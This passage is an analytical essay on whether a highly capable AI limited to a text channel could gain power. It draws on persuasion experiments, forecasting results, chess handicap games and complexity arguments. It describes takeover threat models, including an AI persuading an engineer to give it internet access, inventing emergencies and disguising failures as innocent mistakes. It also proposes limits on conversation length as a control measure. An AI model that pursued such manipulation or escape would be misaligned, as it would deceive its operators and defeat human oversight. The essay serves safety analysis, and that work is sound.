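The protein case is also only one success, and Yudkowsky picked it himself. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That forecast was about timing, while the dispute over proteins was about what intelligence can do, so its failure doesn't undo his success on proteins. Shariatmadari also says that a serial doom-monger can still be right. But any assessment of Yudkowsky's record has to include both the success and the failure.

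### Whether the sceptics' view is testable

The sceptical claim, that no AI people will build could gain power through a text-only channel, is hard to test for some of the same reasons. A takeover would refute it, but too late to help. Before then, a sceptic can explain away any alarming experiment by saying that the volunteers were gullible, that the test wasn't realistic, or that one improper favour isn't power. Someone who holds the opposite view can just as easily explain away an AI's failure by saying that it wasn't capable enough.

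Barnett and colleagues say that AI will pass through a long middle period in which people can observe problems and correct them, and they cite how much more controllable models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. As it stands, this is hard to refute, because good behavior counts as developers' success and bad behavior counts as a problem they have observed and can work to correct. The agents that broke into another company's systems during a cyber test fit both this account and Yudkowsky's. To make their view testable, Barnett and colleagues would have to say what would count as failing to correct a problem in time. It might be a serious fault that went unnoticed for a year, or one that kept coming back after developers thought they had fixed it.

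Sceptics have the advantage of making a claim that can be refuted. They deny that a winning message exists, so a single clear success would prove them wrong, whereas no number of failures could strictly prove the defenders wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and by that standard the sceptics' claim is the better one. It could still be false, however, and Kraus, who thinks the case for doom is unproven, also says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

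It would help if people on both sides wrote down in advance which results would change their minds. Some sceptics have made predictions that could be proved wrong. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

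## The argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion applies the more general idea that extra intelligence stops helping much beyond some point. If this holds for most of what an AI would have to do to gain power, sceptics have a reason to doubt the any-channel argument without anyone running a dangerous test.

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean either of two things:

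- Each gain in intelligence costs more to produce than the last one did.
- Each gain in intelligence achieves less in the world than the last one did.

How hard an improvement is to make doesn't determine how useful it is. A sprinter who runs 100 metres in ten seconds may need a year of training to save another hundredth of a second, and that hundredth may win him a gold medal. A calculator that showed two hundred digits would cost little more than one that shows ten, but few people would ever use the extra digits.

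Only the claim about what extra intelligence can achieve bears directly on the any-channel argument. Rising costs affect whether anyone will build a capable enough system. Such a system might never be built even if it is possible.

### What it costs to make a smarter machine

In early 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for fellow novelist Charlie Stross, arguing against the idea that an AI could become godlike almost overnight by designing better and better versions of itself. Hertling (2014) offered a friendly rebuttal in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying quantities nobody knows precisely. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam at length before trying to refute him.

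Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and modelling molecules is still hard. He suspects that designing minds gets harder in the same way. He says that if the difficulty grows as the square of the intended intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

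That figure can't be right, because, as Gwern points out, the AI could simply copy itself and get 100%. Suppose that a team with an ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2 in a year. On Naam's assumption this takes 2², or 4, units of work. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so in a year it does 8 units, enough to build a successor with an ability of √8, or about 2.83. That is 141% of its own ability. (Naam seems to have divided by the square root of 2 where he should have multiplied.)

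Correcting the slip still doesn't produce an explosion. Each new ability is the square root of four times the previous one, so the series runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and never gets past 4. Naam's second post describes a reader's spreadsheet of similar cases, in which growth levels off in almost every case where difficulty rises faster than in proportion to ability.

But growth levels off here only because each generation has the same computers and one year to work. If computing power also doubles with each generation, the abilities run 2, 4, 8, 16 and keep doubling. Gwern makes this objection in general terms. He adds that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who wrote early accounts of runaway machine intelligence, never required endless growth, only growth that stopped somewhere above the human level. An AI four times as able as the team that built it might already be able to gain power through a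 narrow channel. Naam measures ability only by skill at AI research, so his model doesn't show whether it could.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, found a similar pattern in chess. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, an AI's intelligence would grow over a time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

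His chart uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent rise exponentially. Whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on whether we count rating points or odds, and nobody has settled what to count when the task is designing machines.

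In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman describe a problem that particularly affects long plans. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding success. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, and each step may lead to a dead end, the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, it would finish a twenty-step task 12% of the time and a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but a system acting in the real world usually can't.

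In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) thinks that a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. He welcomes this because superintelligence would then take a long time to arrive. If Reed is right, though, it could also be harder to confine a superintelligence to a text window, because developers can build one only by first deploying its predecessors widely, and by then they may have given it many channels.

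### Problems where being smarter hardly helps

Felten also makes the claim of diminishing returns about achievements. He observes that computers have become about ten billion times more powerful in a few decades without making anyone ten billion times happier, and that each doubling of computing power improves people's health only a little.

*Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, by the political writer Hanania, applies the idea of diminishing returns to power. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the paperclip maximizer is Bostrom's imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips.) Hanania rates his confidence as "pretty low" and calls himself a complete novice on AI. He thinks most problems are either so easy or so hard that extra intelligence makes little difference. Someone who understands what 5 × 5 means can't get much better at solving it. Somebody with an IQ of 120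 would probably give more sensible advice on bringing democracy to China than somebody with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He also thinks no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we are used to, would get Xi Jinping to resign and move to America.

The last example sets an extremely narrow target. An AI seeking power wouldn't need a particular leader to do a particular thing, and could look for whoever was easiest to influence.

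Hanania has a better point about practice. A chess program can practice by playing millions of games against itself because the practice game is the same as the real one. An AI that rehearsed a takeover in a simulation would have to check the simulation against the world, and he says that would require control of the world. It could, however, check small parts without such control, such as how its own readers respond to flattery. The AI could instead act without a plan and try to outsmart whoever it faced at each stage. Hanania replies that each stage would be harder than the last, and that the delay would give people time to adjust and to build other AIs.

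Barak and Edelman explain why extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns for long-term strategy in particular. When people forecast something complicated, the best methods easily beat simple ones over short periods, but their lead shrinks as they look further ahead. Eventually the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra skill doesn't help. Borrowing a phrase from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, they say that effort helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless.

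They imagine a competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human, because unforeseeable events would soon disrupt even the cleverest strategy. They conclude that we will not see a single "nigh-omnipotent" AI pursuing long-term goals by itself.

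This helps against an AI whose plan is too elaborate for people to follow, but the any-channel argument doesn't require an elaborate plan. Getting a password or persuading a reader to run a program is a short task with a clear result, and an AI could look for its next opportunity after each success. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking and marketing, which are both useful for such tasks. A reader commented under their essay that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such strategy exists.

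Proponents of this argument would answer that people will have AI too. Defenders might, for example, use it to prove mathematically that important software is secure. That seems a good reason to expect governments and large companies to put up strong opposition to an AI seeking power. Having AI is less help to someone alone with a text-only adviser, unless another system is checking the advice.

They also doubt that greater intelligence would help an AI much in manipulating people, because it helps people little when they try to talk a dog into giving up a bone. Most dog owners offer the dog something better instead, and an AI could do the same with people, but only if it had something to offer.

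François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, made a more general conjecture in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reports in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet thinks intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, rather than a tower that can keep getting taller. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which leaves little room for improvement once the ball is already very round. If we take the ratio to be the share of the useful information in some data that a mind extracts, a mind that already extracts 90% can improve by only about 11%.

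Chollet says that individual people haven't quite reached the limit. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks that people can mostly get these from tools. Smith, who had suggested something similar a year earlier, doubts this, because people who work together have to explain their ideas to each other, and some patterns may be too diffuse for anyone to explain. Smith's example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a machine write like a person, and AI then learned to do it without them. If human behaviour has patterns like this, an AI could predict it much better than any group of people could, without being any "rounder" in Chollet's sense.

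### Hard computational problems

A travelling salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on his list and returns home. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with twenty there are about 6 × 10^16. Every known method that always finds the shortest route takes enormously more work as the list gets longer. Computational complexity theory is the study of how fast such work grows.

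Gwern reconstructs the case for expecting this kind of difficulty to keep AI weak as an argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in this sense.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve problems only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
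5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will make little difference.

He accepts that the conclusion follows, but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. Of these, steps 1 to 3 are about computation, and only steps 4 and 5 are about the world.

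Against step 1, he replies that the proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has often got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables and stealing keys, without solving the underlying mathematical problem.

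(The NSA example also shows what such shortcuts may require. The agency had submarines, legal powers and staff who could break into buildings. An AI with only a text window would have to find a shortcut that needed none of these, or persuade someone who had them.)

Step 3 is partly right. If a method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about 10 units larger. Gwern replies that better hardware and programs can still greatly increase what an agent can do in practice. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every hard problem efficiently, because they would only need imperfect shortcuts better than ours.

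An agent can also use more computers. Gwern admits that an AI confined to one machine may not be able to do this, but asks, "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?" This treats escape as part of being intelligent, which is the circularity Ball complained about.

Gwern is more convincing about the steps that concern the world. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't eleven times as clever. People have about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, yet people control what happens to cats. He also mentions an investor who beats the market by 1% a year and a racehorse that wins by a fraction of a second. So extra intelligence can bring diminishing returns by one measure and still have enormous consequences.

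Barak and Edelman think that people pulled ahead of other animals mainly by passing on knowledge, and that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later, not because he was smarter. If they're right, the gap between people and cats isn't a good guide to what intelligence can do by itself. But an AI would start with much of the knowledge people have passed on, as alont said in reply to Ball.

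Computers have also done better at mathematics than some people hoped. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, once argued that some mathematical problems are so hard for computers that people who can make progress on them will always have work. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same way, and computers had already won at both. In 2026 Smith wrote that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years.

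None of this shows that the returns to intelligence are high. Gwern concludes that we can learn little from complexity theory about what an AI could do, except that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. He says someone would have to work out how computing turns into skill, and how skill turns into resources and power, to establish real limits on what an AI could do.

### Processes without a shortcut

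Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can predict their outcome with much less computation than it takes to run them. Others are chaotic, so small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially into large errors in predicting their future. Ball relies on limits like these to argue that a takeover would fail.

In a chaotic system, even much more precise measurements extend a forecast only a little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about twenty. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations are useless after about ten days and do worse than a guess based on past weather for that place. Their doubts about predicting human behaviour rest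 on the same kind of chaos in the brain.

Several readers replied that an intelligent agent can steer events without predicting everything. One gave the example of pinball, where a good player can't say where the ball will be in a minute but can keep it in the part of the table where the flippers control it. Another pointed out that steering works only as long as you can keep intervening, and that a few days in the countryside might clear a person's mind of an AI's influence.

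Both replies are useful when thinking about channels. If an AI can send only one message and must foresee its effects a year later, its task is like forecasting the weather. Talking to the same person every day is more like playing pinball, because the AI can see how the person responds to each message before it writes the next. This suggests that developers who worry about manipulation should limit how long an AI talks to any one person, as well as how much it can say. They could also choose by lottery who reads its answers each day, so that even an AI with a perfect model of every employee would not know whom to prepare for.

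### What intelligence cannot replace

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 about how much good a very capable AI could do. He suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. He takes the idea from economics. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help much.

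He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. Suppose a biology project takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need the two months, so the project would go at most six times faster.

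Even so, Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high, and that many more talented researchers could make ten times as many important discoveries. One of his reasons is that researchers often could have made discoveries long before they did. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around the other limits over time, for example by inventing experiments that don't need live animals.

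Amodei is writing about AI that does what people want, so his list is less reassuring here. Legal requirements slow down an AI that respects them, but somebody has to enforce them to stop an AI that doesn't. He also assumes a system that has internet access, can direct experiments, and can run as millions of copies, so we can learn little from his estimates about a system with only a text window.

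Economists have a standard way to describe inputs that can't fully replace each other. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use it to study how AI might affect wages. They divide the economy into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, and combine them into total output Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ sets the weight of the physical part, and ρ sets how easily one part can replace the other. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the parts are substitutes, and more intelligence can make up for a shortage of physical inputs. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. The table compares the two cases with P fixed at 1 and τ at one half.

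| Intelligence (I) | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu think the two are complements, so the returns to intelligence "saturate". They take their value of ρ from estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other in manufacturing, and nobody knows whether that value would hold for a machine much smarter than people. But the formula does show how people who expect AI to transform everything differ from people who don't, since they are in effect assuming different values of ρ.

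The same formula applies to the any-channel argument if P stands for an AI's access and resources. In the middle column, an AI with fixed access and resources can at most double what it achieves, even with unlimited intelligence, so sceptics would be right about such an AI.

Defenders claim, however, that the AI would use what it achieves to get more access. Suppose that in each round it can turn 10% of its output into new access. With unlimited intelligence, its output is twice its access, so its access grows by 20% a round and reaches ten times the starting level in 13 rounds. An AI whose intelligence only kept pace with its access would grow its access by 10% a round and need 25 rounds. Saturation limits how much the AI gains in each round, but not the number of rounds. The result depends much more on the share of output the AI can turn into access. If its only reader never gives it anything,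 that share is zero and its access doesn't grow, however intelligent it is.

Something similar applies to unwritten know-how of the kind Ball describes at TSMC. Smith thinks AI might work it out anyway if companies fitted their factories with sensors and gave employees smart glasses and gloves that recorded everything they did. But the AI would then need far more access than a text window provides.

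### Small advantages in long plans

Even if each gain in intelligence makes an AI only slightly better at any one task, those slight improvements can add up. Gwern illustrates this with chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and Gwern put the best program in 2016 at 3358, a lead of 476 points. The Elo formula gives the program's expected score in a single game:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

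If we treat this expected score as the program's chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But an expected score isn't the same as a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A program that won 88% of its games and drew the rest would have the same expected score and never lose.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* reports that the best chess programs now have ratings above 3600. At 3600, a program's expected score against Carlsen would be about 0.98, though this is only a rough estimate because programs mostly get their ratings by playing each other. The extra 242 points would add very little to the expected score in a single game, but they would reduce the chance of losing a five-game match, calculated as before, from about one in 500 to about one in 26,000.

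The reliability of each step matters even more in a plan where every step has to work than in a match, which the program can win despite losing two games. Suppose that a takeover needs 20 independent steps, each with the same chance of success. If the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. At 99%, it works about 82% of the time. Chollet might fairly call the improvement at each step marginal, but it makes the plan nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

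Suppose that no level of intelligence can raise the chance of success at each step above 20%, perhaps because each step depends on a different person who usually says no. The whole plan then works about once in 95 trillion attempts. But if the AI can make ten independent tries at each step, its chance of getting past any one step rises to about 89%, and the plan works about 10% of the time.

| Chance that a try succeeds | One try at each step | Ten tries at each step | Any number of tries, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the plan |
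|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 12% | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| 20% | About 1 in 95 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |

So it isn't enough to know that the returns to intelligence are diminishing. How high a skill's success rate can go and how many times the AI can try matter more than the slope of the curve. If one skill levels off at 99% success and another at 20%, their curves may be equally flat at the top, but an AI could build a long plan only on the first.

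In the last column, a 10% chance that a failure exposes the AI hardly affects a system that rarely fails, but it makes a system with a 20% ceiling a hundred times less likely to succeed than if it had ten safe tries. If every failure exposed the AI, it would be back to one try at each step.

A smarter AI would try to change these numbers. It could look for a plan with fewer steps, avoid plans that depend on a stubborn person, and make its failures look like innocent mistakes. These skills may also have ceilings, which could be higher or lower than those for persuasion. A text-only adviser with a single reader has fewer such options. If the reader would report its first improper request, and no level of intelligence could raise the chance of persuading that reader above 20%, then its plan has at most a 20% chance of getting past the first step. A 20% chance falls far short of "will not find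 it difficult", but it is also far too high to treat the reader as a safe barrier.

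## What measurements say about the returns to intelligence

We need experiments to find out whether an AI's persuasiveness would level off at 20% or at 99%, and researchers have run some large ones on persuasion through text. There are also good records of how well AI forecasts events and how well chess programs do when they start with fewer pieces. The careers of very intelligent people are a fourth, weaker kind of evidence.

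### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

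The largest model took more than 10,000 times as much computing to train as the smallest. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points of agreement, so every extra point took more computing than the one before. Some of the same researchers had earlier found diminishing returns to model size for single persuasive messages. But GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 52% more through conversation than through a 200-word message.

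Post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model responds, affected persuasiveness more than scale did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, while a hundredfold increase in scale would have added 3.2 on the overall trend. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change a person's mind most, and had the model send that one. This method raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

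Information about the individual added only 0.4 points on average. This counts against the idea that an AI could study one reader and find words that would persuade only him. But the models had just a few facts about each person, such as their age, their party and why they held their opinion, and a year of conversation would reveal far more.

Models were most persuasive when they gave people many factual claims. A prompt telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than one that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. With the information prompt, however, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Lying doesn't seem to explain the prompt's success, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

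Scale is only a rough proxy for intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness among models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways. A small model can apparently become much more persuasive without becoming generally more intelligent. This makes it harder to state the any-channel argument with a single capability threshold, since a model's general ability might be a poor predictor of how well it persuades.

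### AI against champion debaters

None of this shows how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using nearly 19,000 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The experiments on opinions covered ten British policy questions. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

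| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of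 the estimates was higher than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

This is one of the few direct measurements of how a narrower channel affects an AI. Giving the AI fewer words and slowing its replies reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. So developers who restrict a model's bandwidth can expect it to become less persuasive, but not harmless.

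In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading would hardly matter if an AI needed someone's agreement only for the minute it takes to run a program, but it would matter a lot for a plan that depends on keeping supporters for years, unless the AI could keep talking to them.

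### Opinions, donations and broken rules

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people to give up a small amount of money, rather than just change their opinion about a policy. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children, and compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. When participants got another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

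Neither set of experiments tested whether AI can get people to act against their own interests in the sense that matters for the any-channel argument. An engineer who connects a confined AI to the internet, for example, might lose their job. Nobody was going to lose a job for giving 21 pence to a children's charity, and most donors presumably approve of what they did.

Success in these experiments may not carry over to persuading someone to break a rule. The AI was arguing for policies that many people already support and for a respected charity, so it had many good arguments available. Someone who has promised not to unlock a door already knows the most important fact, that the request is forbidden, and more facts may not change their mind.

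On the other hand, the AI's facts don't need to be true. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An AI could therefore invent an emergency, or an instruction from the engineer's boss. But the engineer could check these with a phone call, while participants in a survey have little reason to check what they're told. The experiments don't show whether the AI's ability to invent facts matters more than the engineer's ability to check them.

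*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor chose these two tasks because they think people are already close to the best possible performance at both. The quotations come from a reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that quotes the paper.

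The prediction about persuasion still stands, so the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* is premature in treating both predictions as already false or about to be. The new experiments refute a broader claim that Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make, that trained people are about as persuasive as anything could be. But if skilled debaters are well below the limit at changing opinions, we should be less confident that skilled con artists are close to the limit at getting people to break rules.

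### Forecasting

Their other prediction has been challenged more directly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, although one of the gaps was small enough to be chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said that AI was still behind its professionals but might overtake them by mid-2027.

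On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. One man in Texas built the winning program, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

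This result doesn't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The Cup mixes geopolitics with other subjects and covers only about four months. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and the prediction was mainly about teams. Its scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can reread the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that success in such tournaments is more like "exhibition results" than a strict head-to-head contest. Someone who works with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies, wrote it before the final result.

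The same writer thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. As in the persuasion experiments, AI seems to have caught up with experts largely by getting through more material than they can. We can't tell from either case how much AI would gain from deeper insight.

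The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test, the institute found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and these superforecasters. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and estimates how they would do on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with a human score from two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned to test superforecasters again in the autumn.

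The forecasting prediction hasn't failed yet either, because parity falls short of outperformance. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025, and another year of similar progress would probably refute it.

For an AI trying to gain power, predicting whether oil will reach $100 would be less useful than predicting what a particular engineer would do if he got a particular message. The second is a conditional question, about how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts the blog's writer consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and expected it to improve gradually.

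### Chess with missing pieces

A text-only AI starts with very few resources, while its opponents have laboratories, armies and off switches. Chess is the best place to measure how far skill can make up for such a shortage, because one player can agree to start with fewer pieces, known as giving odds.

In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, then one of the strongest chess programs, which started each game without a knight. He lost the first and won the other five. Volunteers working on another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions of it specifically to play with a handicap. The results below come from two of the project's posts, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the project (Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with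 Leela*).

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, up to international master | 90 minutes each | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
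| Queen, in return for one enemy knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

Most chess players would have called these handicaps absurd, because an extra rook is usually enough for a competent player to win easily, and grandmasters normally resign after losing a queen for a knight. Xiong was the only person to win the queen-for-knight challenge. Several other grandmasters and at least nine international masters failed, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

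Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes. It could not win against perfect replies. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as judged by another program. This supports one part of the any-channel argument, that people in an objectively winning position can still lose to something much more skilful if they have to get nearly every decision right.

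Time to think helps people a great deal. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz but only about 2300 in the slow games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at the slow speed, the game is even against a player rated about 2600 if Leela gives up a knight, and against one rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook. If we put the best programs at about 3600 with all their pieces, a knight is worth roughly 1,000 rating points and a rook roughly 1,200. These values are very approximate, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate games, and Leela moved quickly even when its opponents didn't. An operator who can wait a day before acting on an AI's advice is more like a player in the slow games than one in the blitz games.

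In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan claims that "most tasks aren't like chess". He is right that they differ in several ways that matter here. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules never change. Smerdon couldn't ask his friends to take over when he was losing, put back a piece that Komodo had captured, or switch Komodo off. People facing an AI might be able to do the equivalent of all three.

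A chess player left with only a king can never give checkmate, however good he is. People have studied chess for centuries, so we know that this handicap is hopeless and that a missing rook isn't. Nobody knows which of the two is closer to the handicap of an AI limited to a text window.

### Intelligence and human success

Barak and Edelman, who expect AI chief executives to have little advantage over human ones, say that companies and countries don't draw their leaders from the most intelligent people. This seems to be true. Economists who matched the military test scores of Swedish men with their later careers found that the median chief executive of a large company was well above average in cognitive ability, but that about 17% of men scored at least as high.

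The Swedish records are weaker evidence for diminishing returns than they look. Suppose every extra 15 IQ points multiplied a man's chance of running a large company by 2.6, however high his IQ already was. The median chief executive would then be in the top 17% for intelligence, as the records show. A man with an IQ of 160 would be about 45 times as likely to get the job as a man with an IQ of 100, but such men are so rare that only about one chief executive in 900 would score that high. We would therefore expect most leaders to have ordinary intelligence whether or not intelligence stopped helping at some point.

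To tell these apart, we have to start with people who have very high scores and see what becomes of them. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. Even among those who had scored in the top 1% before they were 13, the higher scorers went on to earn more doctorates and patents. So the returns to intelligence continue within the top 1%, at least in mostly intellectual work. It is less clear whether the same is true of gaining power over other people, because voters and boards of directors judge the person, rather than a piece of work as a patent examiner does.

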